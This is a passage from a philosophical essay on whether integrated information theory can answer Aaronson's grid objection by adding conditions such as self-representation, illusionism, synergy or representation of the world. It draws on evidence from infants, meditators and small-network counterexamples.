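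Aaronson replied that self-reflection might be necessary for a high level of consciousness. He doubted that it was sufficient, since he could easily write an unconscious program that simulated itself simulating itself, and so on. A revised IIT would not need self-reflection to be sufficient, because the theory would also require integration. Aaronson's other objection, that many conscious animals may not reflect on themselves at all, is more serious for this revision.

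### Illusionist integrated information theory

McQueen's illusionist version of IIT is the most fully developed attempt to add such a condition. He defines an experience by its function, as a mental state that the senses directly produce. Illusionists accept that people have experiences in this sense but deny that these states have felt qualities. McQueen follows the philosopher Keith Frankish in calling physical properties "quasi-phenomenal" when introspection mistakes them for felt ones. When someone looks at a red ball, introspection detects some property of their brain state and represents it as an inexplicable feeling of redness, which the person then sincerely reports.

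Illusionism replaces the hard problem with the "illusion problem" of explaining why experiences seem to have felt qualities. McQueen thinks scientists could solve this problem, because they would only have to explain how the brain produces certain judgments. Illusionism has many critics. In *Not Disillusioned*, Frankish sorts the philosophers who commented on his defence of it into advocates, explorers, sceptics and opponents.

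An illusion must get its content from somewhere, and McQueen uses IIT to explain where. Chemists once believed that burning things released a substance called phlogiston. No such substance exists, but they formed the concept by thinking confusedly about fire and combustion, which are real. McQueen argues that the concept of felt experience must likewise be partly accurate, and that the accurate part is integrated information. On this view, introspection correctly represents an experience as a unified whole but wrongly represents it as felt.

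He therefore rewrites IIT's axioms as claims about how introspection represents quasi-phenomenal properties, and adds a sixth.

| | Axiom: introspection represents quasi-phenomenal properties as… | Postulate: to have such properties, a system must have… |
|---|---|---|
| Illusion (new) | felt, although they are not | the type of physical property that introspection systematically misrepresents as felt |
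| Intrinsic existence | intrinsic, private and immediately known | causal power over itself |
| Composition | made up of many distinctions | parts with causal power within the system |
| Information | specific, through their differences from others | a causal structure that distinguishes its state at one time from its states at others |
| Integration | unified | a causal structure that does not reduce to those of its parts |
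| Exclusion | definite in content and in scale | a causal structure that belongs to one set of elements, the most integrated one |

All five original postulates survive, but on different grounds. Tononi treats the axioms as certain, whereas McQueen assumes that introspection is accurate but is prepared to revise a postulate if evidence from the brain suggests otherwise. If introspection were wrong about everything, only the illusion postulate would remain.

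This flexibility lets McQueen respond to an old complaint about IIT, that its information axiom and the matching postulate are about different things. The axiom is about alternatives at a single moment, since an experience of blue is partly what it is because it is not one of green. The postulate is about which earlier and later states a system's present state allows. McQueen can say that when we introspect, we correctly detect that the brain state rules out alternatives but are wrong about which kind. However, he could explain away almost any mismatch between an axiom and a postulate this way, so the axioms give the postulates little support. McQueen largely accepts this. He thinks the case for IIT should begin with evidence such as the contrast between the cerebrum and the cerebellum, and reflection on experience should then help to refine the measure.

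### Does the illusion postulate exclude the grid?

McQueen has two answers to the problem of the logic gates. The first is that nothing has felt experiences, so the grid has none. This is trivially true on his view, but it applies equally to people. The second, which he also gives for the pair of copying gates, is that people introspectively represent their states as felt, while a grid built only to have a high Φ has no mechanism for doing so.

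As with the pair, this second answer does not follow from the postulate alone, and only the further requirement of introspection excludes the grid. On McQueen's account, introspection misrepresents integrated information, which a large grid has in abundance, and he even refers to the grid's quasi-phenomenal properties.

McQueen's definition of an experience would exclude the grid only if the grid is isolated. If experiences are states that the senses produce, an isolated grid has none, so it cannot have properties of experiences. But a grid with a camera attached would pass, even though attaching a camera has nothing to do with introspection.

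A better repair would reword the postulate to require that the system's own introspection represent the property as felt. This would exclude the grid, but the condition would then depend entirely on what counts as introspection. McQueen acknowledges that there is no uncontroversial account of how introspection could be sensitive to anything, let alone to integrated information. He speculates that it might respond to something that accompanies integration, such as activity spreading rapidly through electrically coupled neurons.

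The repair also raises the question of who is under the illusion. Integrated information belongs to the complex, but the introspective mechanism may lie partly outside it, because the exclusion postulate would leave the mechanism out unless including it raised the system's integrated information. McQueen can say that the whole person is under the illusion, because he no longer needs the complex to be the subject of a felt experience. A supporter of ordinary IIT identifies the subject with the complex, so they would have to show that the complex contains the mechanism.

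In McQueen's theory, integrated information measures how strong the illusion is. He predicts that people whose introspected states have more integrated information will have stronger intuitions that consciousness cannot be explained physically. He concedes that this would be hard to test, since such intuitions may come from theories people have learned. For example, a student who gave up dualism after a philosophy course would presumably not have lost any integrated information.

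McQueen therefore keeps much of IIT, including its calculation, but no longer uses it to measure felt experience. Tononi and Boly, by contrast, describe their approach as "consciousness-first". McQueen's change is a large concession for anyone who wanted to save IIT because it takes experience seriously.

### An illusionist layer

In *Illusionism Big and Small*, the neuroscientist Michael Graziano (2024) reaches a similar theory by asking how people come to say that they are conscious. Suppose Bob says there is a red apple in front of him. Light from the apple reaches his eyes, and his visual system builds a simplified model of the apple. The model supplies information to the brain networks he thinks with, and these drive his speech. If any of these steps were missing, he could not report the apple.

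Suppose Bob adds that he has a subjective experience of the apple. Graziano argues that this report needs a similar chain, with a model in Bob's brain that represents him as having an experience. Having the experience is not enough for him to report it. Bob's brain also has a complex pattern of blood flow, but he can't introspect on it because his brain doesn't turn that pattern into information available for thought and speech.

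Theories of consciousness usually try to explain how neurons produce a feeling, a step Graziano calls Arrow A. They rarely explain how the feeling then affects neurons so that people can know and talk about it, which he calls Arrow B. To add Arrow B to IIT, Graziano proposes that the brain detects how integrated its information is and builds a rough model of that state. The model is so schematic that it depicts integration as an intangible feeling, and people report what it depicts. Under this revised theory, which he calls i-IIT, objects without such a model, such as a plain grid, have no relationship to consciousness, however much integrated information they contain.

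This handles the grid more cleanly than McQueen's postulate does, because the condition requires an actual model in the system. Its weaknesses, according to Graziano, are that it is unclear whether neurons can detect integration at all and why a brain would evolve to do so. A model of the arm helps the brain control the arm, but he knows of no comparable use for a model of integrated information.

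His criticism of the original theory is less convincing. According to IIT, the experience is the cause–effect structure, not a feeling that emerges from the brain and must then act back on it, so neurons have no separate thing to detect. Graziano's question still applies in a different form, because Φ depends on what a system would do in many states that it isn't in, and IIT does not explain how the speech areas get information about that. A defender can reply that being able to talk about an experience is separate from having it.

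That reply shows where the argument for a self-model needs illusionism. Graziano makes a good case that people could not believe or say that they are conscious unless their brains represented them as conscious. But unless consciousness is nothing more than being represented as conscious, it does not follow that consciousness itself requires a self-model. Someone who thinks felt experience is real can accept every link in Bob's chain and still hold that a baby feels pain without any model of itself as feeling it.

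The illusionist layer also works without IIT. Graziano also adds it to global workspace theory, by supposing that the brain models its own workspace. This model has an obvious use, because what enters the workspace largely determines behaviour, and a controller works better with a model of what it controls. In his own attention schema theory, the brain models its attention. If requiring a self-model excludes the grid in all these theories, the grid gives no reason to prefer the one based on IIT. McQueen anticipates this objection and answers that combining illusionism with IIT solves problems for both, though most of the problems he lists are problems for IIT.

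### Self-models and felt experience

Other theories require self-representation without treating felt experience as an illusion. Weisberg and Rosenthal (2025), in *Higher-order theories of consciousness*, start from the commonsense idea that a mental state is conscious when a person is aware of being in it. They explain this awareness by a second, higher-order state that is about the first. A theory that combined this idea with IIT would have the same problem as McQueen's introspective mechanism if the second state lay outside the complex. The self-representational version, as *Survey of Consciousness Theory from Computational Perspective* (2023) describes it, makes the higher-order state part of the state it is about. This version fits IIT better because one structure could contain both states.

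*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a survey of theories, describes a more demanding arrangement, in which the brain combines its sensory processing into a single model of the world that includes a model of the self. The whole model then becomes an input to the system that produced it. *A Modular Theory of Subjective Consciousness for Natural and Artificial Minds* (2025) proposes that consciousness emerges when the outputs of three modules, for abstraction, narration and evaluation, combine in one temporary structure. Self-relevance is a feature of that structure, but the theory does not require explicit thoughts about oneself. Both proposals keep something like integration, but neither adds to IIT's own formula, so a supporter of IIT would have to translate "self-model" or "self-relevance" into causes and effects.

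The translation is difficult. *Meta-representations as representations of processes* notes that it becomes unclear what a meta-representation is once someone tries to build one into an artificial system. *TEVSER*, a theory of evolving self-representations, describes eleven levels of self-representation, each a property of the whole system, and suggests that higher levels correspond qualitatively to higher values of Φ. If this correspondence held for every system, a large grid with high Φ would also score well on self-representation, and the condition would not exclude such systems.

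Tallam (2026), in *Consciousness as Uncommon Self-Knowledge*, does provide a formula. This preprint, which Tallam developed with an AI collaborator, uses the idea of synergy, meaning information that several parts carry jointly and that none carries alone. An XOR gate with two random inputs is a simple example. Either input by itself is no help in predicting the output, but the two together determine it. Tallam's condition is that a system's parts must carry synergistic information about the system's own next state:

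Syn(S₁, …, Sₙ → Sₜ₊₁) > 0.

Here S₁ to Sₙ are the parts at present, and Sₜ₊₁ is the whole system one step later. Ordinary self-monitoring does not count as consciousness, because several parts of a brain can each carry the same information about the brain. Tallam classes this shared information as metacognition and reserves consciousness for synergistic information. The theory is still about real experience, but Tallam presents the identity between experience and synergistic information as a conjecture and does not claim to explain why it holds.

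Tallam concludes that a single XOR gate fails because it has information only about its inputs, and that Aaronson's expander graph fails because it has no self-model. But the formula does not include a self-model. Two XOR gates that each read the present states of both meet the condition if all four states of the pair are equally likely, because neither gate's state alone carries any information about the pair's next state, while the two together carry one bit. Tallam recognises the risk of false positives and replies that the information must be about the system's integrated future state, but in this example it is about the next state of the whole pair.

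Tallam cites evidence that anaesthesia and Alzheimer's disease reduce synergy in the brain while preserving or increasing shared information. Tallam accepts that these findings do not directly confirm the proposal, since they concern synergy in general and not information a brain has about itself. They would also fit a theory that required integration but not self-representation.

*Organizational transitions in awareness* proposes that integration may support a coherent experience of the world whether or not a system recursively models itself. That would explain why adult humans can reflect on their experiences without implying that every conscious creature must be able to.

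### Infants and animals

Aaronson believes that dogs and horses are moderately conscious, and is even more confident about dolphins, apes and human toddlers. He points out that it isn't clear whether any of them can reflect on themselves reflecting on themselves. If they can't, a theory that requires this ability gets some fairly clear cases wrong.

A supporter could make self-reflection a matter of degree, as Gowers did, so that a horse with one layer of self-reflection would be less conscious than a person with several. Every conscious creature would still need at least one layer. If the revised theory multiplied Φ by the number of layers, a creature with none would score zero, and a newborn baby in pain might have none.

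The alternative is to require a simpler kind of self-representation. James Cross, another of Aaronson's commenters, pointed out that Eurasian magpies pass the mirror test, which checks whether an animal recognises its own reflection. He noted that their brains are far smaller than an ape's, which suggests that some kinds of self-representation do not need a large brain. But the mirror test would make a poor minimum standard, because an animal could feel hunger or pain without being able to connect its reflection with its own body, as the test requires.

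Graziano's condition is easier to meet than McQueen's. The model in i-IIT operates without deliberate thought, like the brain's model of the arm, so an animal might have one without having any concept of a mind. McQueen's condition requires the kind of introspection that lets a person know, for instance, that she is seeing a red ball. A newborn may see a ball but presumably doesn't know that it is seeing one. On McQueen's version, there may then be nothing it is like to be that baby, in the only sense of the phrase that he thinks applies to anyone.

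Neither infants nor grids can confirm that they have experiences. But toddlers closely resemble people who can describe what they feel, so the belief that toddlers are conscious is better supported than the belief that a grid feels nothing. Adopting a condition strict enough to exclude toddlers would mean rejecting the better-supported belief to preserve the other.

### Losing the sense of self

Some adults report experiences in which the self disappears, and can describe them afterwards. *Psychedelics, meditation, and self-consciousness* compares such experiences in people who meditate or take drugs such as psilocybin, LSD and DMT, using brain imaging, detailed interviews and accounts posted online. It is a theory-driven synthesis rather than a systematic meta-analysis, so it is better evidence that people report these states than of how common they are.

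If the reports are accurate, consciousness does not require every kind of self-representation. A person who briefly has no thoughts about who they are and no sense of where their body ends may still be intensely conscious of colours and sounds. Requiring a life story or a sense of one's body would wrongly exclude them. This supports Tononi and Boly's claim that people can have experiences with no notion of self.

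A supporter can reply that the brain still contained a smaller self-model, perhaps one that tracked only attention. People's ability to report the state afterwards does not show this, because the brain may not have recorded at the time that the self was missing. A person can remember a bright light without having represented, when they saw it, that they were seeing it. They might notice only later that the memory includes no sense of themselves.

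Illusionists can also say that the person's introspection was not working during the episode, so there was nothing it was like to be them. When introspection resumed, it represented the remembered brain states as having been felt. On this view, a person could sincerely describe a selfless experience whether or not they had had one, which makes the illusionist version difficult to test with such reports. Someone who believes in felt experience has no reason to accept this explanation unless they have independent grounds for the self-model condition.

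### Awareness without content

Some meditators report being awake and aware with no thoughts, perceptions or sense of self. The experimental evidence comes mainly from electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp.

In *Decreased electrophysiological activity represents the conscious state of emptiness in meditation*, Hinterberger, Schmidt and colleagues (2014) used 64 electrodes to record 50 people with varying experience of meditation. The participants tried to reach a wakeful state of "thoughtless emptiness". They also did two other kinds of meditation, one focusing their attention and the other keeping it open to whatever happened. According to *Consciousness Without Content*, a 2020 review, emptiness reduced electrical activity at both high and low frequencies. The researchers had to rely on participants' reports that they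 had reached the state, and people who vary in proficiency may not mean the same thing by "emptiness".

*Content-Free Awareness* (Winter, LeVan and colleagues, 2020) describes an EEG and functional magnetic resonance imaging study of one expert meditator, who reported awareness without content towards the end of the session. According to the review, during this period his alpha rhythms weakened, his theta rhythms strengthened, and connections weakened in the rear part of the default mode network, a set of brain regions often linked to thinking about oneself. One would expect these weaker connections if self-representation had decreased. But the study involved only one person, and weaker connections do not show that every self-model was gone.

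A larger study, *Distilling the neurophenomenological signatures of pure awareness during Transcendental Meditation*, compared 33 experienced practitioners with matched controls who counted silently. Transcendental Meditation is a standardised technique that reliably leads people to report awareness with minimal content. The practitioners traced more intense and more variable pure awareness than the controls did, regardless of how many years they had practised. Their EEG recordings differed from the controls' most clearly in the signal's unpredictability over time and its non-rhythmic component. These results make it less likely that the state is peculiar to one expert, although "minimal content" could still include a minimal representation of the self.

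A project described by the research funder Tiny Blue Dot uses 256 electrodes to record long-term meditators from two traditions during closed retreats. In preliminary results, fast gamma activity was lower during pure consciousness than during mind wandering, watching a film, imagining the same film or active thinking. The project aims to show that people can be vividly conscious while most neurons in the conscious part of the brain fire only at a low background rate. That would fit IIT, in which a structure of causes and effects can exist with little activity. It would be harder to reconcile with theories that require the brain to actively model itself, although a small self-model might need few active neurons.

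Gaps in consciousness could be mistaken for contentless experiences. *Behavioral, experiential, and physiological signatures of mind blanking* examines moments when awake people report that their minds were blank. During these moments, distant areas of the cortex shared less information, the brain represented outside stimuli less well, and areas at the back of the cortex seemed to fall quiet. The study presents these changes as expected in a waking state without conscious content. But according to most theories, the back of the cortex is important for consciousness, so the findings also fit a brief loss of consciousness. A meditator who describes a vivid, lasting awareness provides better evidence of contentless experience than someone who says only that nothing was on their mind.

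Even a vivid report can be interpreted in two ways. *Minimal phenomenal experience* (2020), which draws on accounts from contemplative practitioners, asks whether a conscious system can be aware only of awareness itself. If that happens in these states, they do not count against requiring self-representation, because the meditator still represents their own awareness and nothing else, which is what some versions of the requirement call for. Alternatively, the state may have no content, as *Consciousness Without Content* allows. In that case nothing in it represents the self, and the requirement is false.

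Researchers cannot yet use brain recordings to decide between these interpretations, because nobody knows what a representation of bare awareness would look like in an EEG signal. Graziano suggests identifying what a brain model represents by finding what it varies with, as the brain's model of the arm usually varies with the arm's position. To do this for awareness, researchers would need a signal that rises and falls with awareness but is not simply part of the activity producing it. Without such a signal, a supporter can always suppose that some small self-model survived. That model would contain only a state registering that awareness is present, without a body, a past or any thoughts, and the supporter would have to explain what makes a state count as registering this.

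## Whether simple systems could meet the added conditions too

The weaker a condition is made so that meditators, dreamers and newborn babies can meet it, the easier it is to build a simple system that meets it too. Some critics suspect that a trivial system could meet almost any precisely stated condition.

### Self-simulating programs and exploding cameras

Aaronson argued that an unconscious program could meet a requirement for self-reflection by simulating itself simulating itself. He said it could run to far more levels of this recursion than any human has managed, and that even Quicksort, a standard method for sorting a list, would arguably do as a counterexample. Quicksort picks one item, puts the smaller items before it and the larger ones after it, and then applies the same procedure to each of the two shorter lists.

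Quicksort is a weak counterexample, because it calls itself without containing any description of itself. A commenter named Dániel doubted that Douglas Hofstadter, a well-known advocate of the recursive view, would accept plain recursion or simulation as enough. He thought Hofstadter meant something more like the ability to sense one's own internal computation directly. But Dániel expected that someone could find a counterexample to that definition too. He thought the everyday notion of consciousness is a hodgepodge, so no tidy definition will match it exactly, and a critic can always find something that fits one but not the other.

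Requiring information about the world has a similar problem. In reply to the commenter who wanted to measure consciousness by the information needed to predict a system's behaviour, Aaronson also gave the example of a very high-resolution camera, which takes in far more bits than a person does and simply stores them. One could object that storing a picture is not behaviour, so he changed the example to let someone ask the camera about any bit in its memory. The camera explodes if the bit is a 1 and does nothing if it is a 0, so predicting what it will do requires knowing every bit.

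Neither example refutes a revised IIT, which would still require integration. A program on an ordinary computer fails that test whatever it simulates, and so does a camera whose pixels don't affect one another. A counterexample has to be integrated and also meet the added condition. Another commenter suggested that IIT might contain a further criterion that Aaronson's matrices failed. Aaronson answered that he would then modify them to satisfy it. He didn't expect this to be hard, but left it to readers to do.

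### The small network argument

Herzog, Esfeld and Gerstner (2007) argued more generally, in *Consciousness & the small network argument*, that for each model of consciousness they considered, there is a very small network that has the features the model describes but that nobody would want to call conscious.

| Proposed basis of consciousness | Small network that has it |
|---|---|
| Recurrent processing, in which signals return to where they started | two neurons connected to each other |
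| Synchronised firing | three interconnected neurons |
| Competition that settles into a stable state | three competing neurons, three input neurons and one that controls vigilance |
| A loop of perception and action | a thermostat, modelled as a sensor neuron and a neuron that switches the heater |
| High complexity, as Tononi and Gerald Edelman measured it in 1998 | nine neurons in three weakly linked groups |

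The last case matters most here because that measure came from Tononi's own earlier work. It is higher for clusters of units that are only loosely connected to the rest of the network and have many possible internal states. Suppose nine neurons are divided into groups of three, and p bits describe the state of each neuron. Each group settles the first bit by majority vote in 100 milliseconds and each later bit in half the time of the one before. The neurons in a group therefore agree on all p bits within 200 milliseconds, however large p is, so nine neurons can reach a high score.

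Herzog and colleagues consider the conditions usually added to exclude simple systems. A small network may need only one extra input, from a second small group of neurons, to have attention. Requiring cognition would not exclude simple systems either, since a basic calculator finds the square root of 2 better than most people. They also see no reason why a chain of ten billion neurons, each connected only to its immediate neighbours, should be more capable of consciousness than a chain of three.

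*Hard criteria for empirical theories of consciousness* (Doerig, Schurger and Herzog, 2020) applied the argument to 13 theories and found that many face a dilemma. If a theory states its mechanism exactly, a small network can usually implement it. For example, two outlying neurons connected to a small recurrent centre make a global workspace. If a theory describes its mechanism loosely, for instance by requiring "thoughts" in the everyday human sense, small networks don't qualify, but nobody can tell which animals or machines do.

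The proposals for self-representation divide in the same way. Tallam's formula is exact, and two XOR gates satisfy it. McQueen's introspection requirement excludes the gates, but he has no settled account of what introspection is. Doerig and colleagues thought Graziano's attention schema theory escapes the small network argument because modeling attention plausibly requires some complexity, but they warned that an exact definition might make the argument apply again. Michel and Lau, in *Higher-order theories do just fine*, asked whether fairly simple artificial networks might already meet the requirement, at least to some degree.

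Tononi can accept that small networks are conscious. Doerig and colleagues object that this makes the line between conscious and unconscious systems arbitrary, because there are no clear cases among small networks to check it against. Albantakis (2025), in *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness*, agrees that nobody can check whether such a network is conscious. She holds that people can validate a theory only through their own experience, as healthy adults who can report it. Someone who adds a condition to exclude grids can't so easily accept that small networks are conscious, because the judgment that grids feel nothing applies just as well to a network of two gates.

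A revised theory could still give a thermostat a score close to zero, since Aaronson had little objection to that. But it needs a condition under which trivial systems score low at every size.

### A grid with a sensor

The numbers in this example are invented. A grid has a Φ of 1,000 and carries no information about the world. Someone joins it to a sensor unit that carries one bit, such as whether a lamp is on. The table shows the result under each of the three rules for combining a condition with Φ. The filter passes anything that carries at least one bit.

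| Invented system | Φ | Bits about the present world | Filter | Product | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid alone | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Grid with a sensor unit | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 |
| Waking brain | 1,000 | 500 | 1,000 | 500,000 | 500 |
| Dreaming brain | 1,000 | 0.01 | 0 | 10 | 0.01 |

Under the filter, a grid with a single sensor that detects a lamp keeps its whole Φ, so it counts as being as conscious as the waking brain. Multiplication also gives the grid 1,000. Only the third rule gives it a low score, 1. But that rule gives a vividly dreaming brain just 0.01, a hundredth of the grid's score, because the dreaming brain has almost no information about its present surroundings.

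Lowering the grid's score further wouldn't help the dreamer, and counting what the dreamer learned in the past would mean replacing the measure. A single sensor can also provide more than one bit. For example, a sensor could feed one corner of a square grid of a million XOR gates, which has a Φ of about 1,000 by Aaronson's estimate. All the gates start in the off state. At each step, every gate takes the XOR of its immediate neighbours, and the corner gate also includes the sensor's reading.

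A signal travels one gate per step. After 1,000 steps, only the first reading has reached the far end of the grid's edge, so we can read it from the last gate. We can then work out how it affected the other gates, cancel those effects, and find the second reading from the next gate back. Repeating this as far as the corner recovers all 1,000 readings. If each was equally likely to be on or off, the grid's state holds 1,000 bits about the world, 999 of them about readings the sensor no longer shows. The grid's score, the smaller of the two figures, is then about 1,000, twice the waking brain's score in the table.

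### Making the integrated structure do the representing

A supporter might answer that the sensor represents information and the grid integrates it, whereas in a brain the same structure does both. The revised theory could therefore count only what the units of the complex represent. A sensor that only feeds into the grid lies outside the complex, so its bit would not count.

This condition excludes a representing device that has no effect on the grid. It doesn't exclude the million-gate grid, in which the gates themselves hold the record. A supporter could also require that a record guide something before it counts as a representation, but connecting a motor to the grid would easily meet that requirement. If the theory requires only integration, information about the world and some use of that information, the seven-unit grid that Grasso, Haun and Tononi simulated already qualifies.

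One could also measure how much of the structure carries the information. Perceptual richness, the measure from Mayner and colleagues, does this by weighting each distinction and relation by how much a stimulus triggers it (its triggering coefficient). The latest reading from a corner sensor directly affects one gate in a million, so it triggers little of the structure. But suppose every gate has its own pixel, making the grid a camera whose pixels are wired together. If the gates start from a fixed state, the picture determines the next state of every gate. Every triggering coefficient is then 1, so the grid's perceptual richness equals its Φ.

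A similar change adds self-representation to a grid that is integrated and carries information about the world, and the resulting system can still be described in two sentences. Each gate gets a partner that copies its state at each step, and the gate's next state is the XOR of its neighbours, its partner and its pixel. The partners therefore hold a complete record of the gates' previous states, and this record affects what the gates do next. Given the pixels' readings, each state of the grid has only one possible past, a property that version 4.0 favours. By the rough estimate for reversible grids, φs still grows with the square root of the number of gates.

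One could object that the partners only copy, while a self-model simplifies and predicts. That may be right, but the objection needs a definition of a model that includes whatever a newborn baby's brain does and excludes a grid with a few more units that summarise or forecast. Albantakis recommends toy models for this kind of work, and asks, for example, what a global workspace would look like if someone tried to build one. Supporters of an added condition could test their definition in the same way, by looking for the simplest device that meets it.

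### Setting a threshold of richness

Another reply is to require a large amount of representation. A threshold of 100 bits would exclude the grid that registers only a lamp, and the waking brain in the table would easily meet it. But the threshold would not exclude the million-gate grid, which has 1,000 bits, or the wired camera, which gains a bit with every black-and-white pixel.

Raising the threshold doesn't solve this, because it must stay below the score of every person who is clearly conscious, including someone with very little in view. Suppose, to invent another figure, that the lowest such score is 200 bits. A camera with a million black-and-white pixels would score 5,000 times that. A threshold works only if adding more of the same parts cannot raise the score, and most measures of information don't meet this condition. Herzog and colleagues' chain of ten billion neurons illustrates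 the same problem with size.

A trivial system's operation can be stated in a line or two, so a supporter of the theory could instead require variety, meaning that even the shortest complete description of a system must be long. Enlarging a uniform grid barely lengthens its description, so this condition excludes grids of every practical size. But it admits randomly wired networks, because describing one requires listing its connections. Random sparse networks are typically expander graphs, the kind Aaronson used in his original argument, so an unconscious expander would still meet the condition if it were wired at random.

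Requiring useful variety, such as many responses suited to different situations, would exclude random wiring. The theory would then need a list of situations and a standard of suitability, and the cause–effect structure provides neither. It would also need a threshold of variety that a baby meets and a sophisticated thermostat doesn't. The threshold has to be low enough to include humans, but the only reason to set it high enough to exclude simple systems is the judgment that they feel nothing.

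If the condition is a matter of degree, the theory doesn't need an exact cutoff, but it has to count small networks as slightly conscious. That seems acceptable for a theory that aims only to answer Aaronson's objection. The theory still needs a measure of richness that stays low for simple systems even when they are large, and neither bits nor description length does this.

### Requiring several things at once

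Several conditions might together be sufficient for consciousness even if none is sufficient alone. This is compatible with the view of Herzog and colleagues, who think that recurrence, attention and complexity are important but often "trivially necessary rather than sufficient". Their argument shows that each theory is missing something, but not that every combination of conditions would fail.

Combining conditions helps exclude simple systems only if meeting one condition makes another harder to meet. If a small part can meet each condition without interfering with the others, a simple system can include all the parts. The two-layer grid met three conditions together in this way. Some requirements add no difficulty. Ross, the commenter who devised the Quine Criteria, also wanted a conscious system to be resilient, meaning that a small change would leave its Φ nearly the same. A grid of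 a million gates should meet this requirement easily, because altering one gate affects only a few of the roughly thousand connections that its minimum cut severs.

Global workspace theory provides a more demanding test. *A Case for AI Consciousness* (2024) proposes four conditions that are jointly necessary and sufficient for consciousness if that theory is correct:

1. The system contains modules that work in parallel.
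2. Their representations compete to pass through a bottleneck into a workspace, and both the modules and the workspace influence which ones win.
3. The workspace maintains the winners and manipulates them, partly to make them more coherent with one another and over time.
4. It broadcasts the results back to enough of the modules.

The paper then describes a system that would meet all four. It is built around a large language model and has separate modules for perceptions, for beliefs, and for desires and plans. A function periodically selects the ten most salient perceptions for the workspace, along with the 40 beliefs, desires and plans that score highest for importance, relevance and recency. The paper calls the changes needed to turn an existing design into this one "technically trivial".

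A large language model is hardly a trivial system, but something far simpler seems to meet the four conditions. Three modules could each produce a number and a strength. The workspace would admit the strongest entry, with a bonus for numbers close to those it already held. It would keep the last two winners, move them closer together if they were far apart, and send them back to all three modules. This would take only a few lines of code, and someone could build the same device in hardware and connect it to a grid in both directions. Naccache (2020), who has contributed to the neuronal version of the theory since 2001, maintains that it can solve the small network argument. But the four conditions don't specify how rich the modules' representations must be, and a supporter would have to do so, which brings back the problem of the threshold.

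Michel and Lau have a better case, because one of their conditions is hard to meet. They defend a theory on which the brain monitors whether its sensory activity reflects reality. The monitoring mechanism must distinguish activity the brain generated itself from activity triggered from outside, and meaningful signals from noise. Most importantly, it must send its output to a general system for forming beliefs and making rational decisions. They make a similar defence of the related theory that a conscious state requires a higher-order thought. Such a thought needs concepts, and they doubt that small networks can have any, though they concede that this depends on one's theory of concepts.

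The requirement for general reasoning does keep small networks out. A few units could probably perform crude versions of the first two tasks, for instance by comparing a signal with a record of what the system had just produced and ignoring weak inputs, but nobody knows how to get general reasoning from a handful of units or from a uniform grid. The monitor must also feed the reasoning system, so unrelated devices placed side by side wouldn't satisfy the theory.

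General reasoning would fit awkwardly into a revised IIT, because a reasoning system is defined largely by what it can do, whereas IIT assigns consciousness without regard to function. Proponents would have to specify whether the reasoning system must lie inside the complex, and if so, they would be making a claim about which brain areas belong there. They would also have to set the standard of reasoning. A standard that newborn babies and most animals meet must be much lower than the one that makes the condition so hard for a small network, which would give critics another chance to build a simple system that passes.

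Doerig and colleagues warn that an ingredient added to repair a theory may explain more about consciousness than the theory's original mechanism does. If requiring general reasoning were enough to exclude every grid, chain and thermostat, integration would not be needed to exclude them. It would belong in the theory only if it explained differences within brains that can reason, such as the difference between waking and dreamless sleep.

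## What an added condition costs in exactness

A requirement for general reasoning would exclude grids, but nobody can yet state it as a formula. IIT's main attraction is its formulas. Given a complete table of a system's transition probabilities, they are supposed to determine whether the system is conscious, how conscious it is and what its experience is like, without anyone having to judge whether it "really" thinks or understands. Researchers have no agreed formula for representation either, so a revised theory that requires it may give no result for some systems where IIT gives a definite one.

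### Universal theories

Kanai and Fujisawa (2024), in *Toward a universal theory of consciousness*, call a theory universal if it can determine whether any fully described dynamical system, such as a brain, a hurricane or a computer, is conscious. The description covers how the system's states change, for example in a table of transition probabilities. The theory must not rely on how an observer interprets those states. It should also identify which part of the system is conscious and, ideally, whether its experience is more like seeing or hearing.

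Kanai and Fujisawa count IIT as universal, at least for systems with discrete states, and give information closure theory as another example. The second example is doubtful, since Chang and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not pick out a unique environment. Higher-order theories do not qualify because they have no rigorous definition of a meta-representation. If y is a meta-representation of x whenever y is some function of x, then every layer of an artificial neural network is a meta-representation of the layer before it. If a meta-representation is instead an estimate of uncertainty, then any network that converts its final scores into probabilities has one, including most image-recognition networks. They consider both definitions too easy to meet and leave the search for a better one to others.

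A theory that predicted only whether anaesthetised patients feel pain would be very useful without being universal. But judging whether a grid is conscious requires a rule that applies far beyond brains. A universal theory can still be wrong, and Aaronson objects that IIT gives a definite wrong answer.

A theory that required both integration and representation would keep part of IIT's universality. Under such a theory, a system with zero φs would be unconscious whether or not it represented anything. A system that plainly represented nothing would also be unconscious, and nobody would need to calculate its φs. This is a small advantage over IIT, whose answer for a particular large grid depends on a calculation that nobody can carry out. The theory would not settle the remaining cases, which are integrated systems that represent something in one sense but not in another, such as a grid wired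 to a camera or a brain organoid.

### Four choices in defining representation

Suppose a unit inside a complex receives signals from a light sensor and switches on whenever a nearby lamp is lit. Whether this unit represents anything, and how much, depends on at least four choices.

The unit might represent the lamp, the light that reaches the sensor or the current in the wire. As long as everything works, all three vary together, so the unit carries the same information about each. A definition that requires a system to represent the world therefore needs some reason to choose the lamp over the current.

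The result also depends on the period one considers, even though the unit itself is the same. If the lamp has been on continuously for the past month, there was no uncertainty about it during that month, so the unit carried no information. If the lamp was on for half of the past ten years, the unit carries one bit over those ten years.

The amount of information also depends on the grain, the level of detail at which one describes the system. Suppose two units match when the lamp is off and differ when it is on, with the two possible patterns equally likely in each case. Neither unit alone carries any information about the lamp, but the pair carries one bit. Recording only whether at least one unit is on gives 0.31 bits.

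The fourth choice is whether a system can misrepresent. Suppose someone reverses the sensor's wiring, so that the unit is on exactly when the lamp is off. The unit still carries one full bit, because anyone who knew about the reversal could work out the lamp's state. Measures of information therefore can't identify the unit as wrong. A definition can do so only if it includes a standard for what the unit is supposed to indicate, which might come from evolution, learning, a designer's intentions or an observer. But a definition that leaves out error cannot describe a hallucination as a false representation of the world.

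IIT has rules for two of these choices. It gives every possible state of the system equal weight, so past frequencies don't matter, and it uses the grain at which integrated information is highest. A revised theory could use both rules by adopting the complex's own grain and giving equal weight to every possible state of the environment. Equal weighting would require a list of those states, and there are many ways to draw one up. The theory would also need rules for which external thing a state represents and when the state misrepresents it. IIT doesn't need these because it doesn't have to specify what a state is about.

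### Whether the environment can matter

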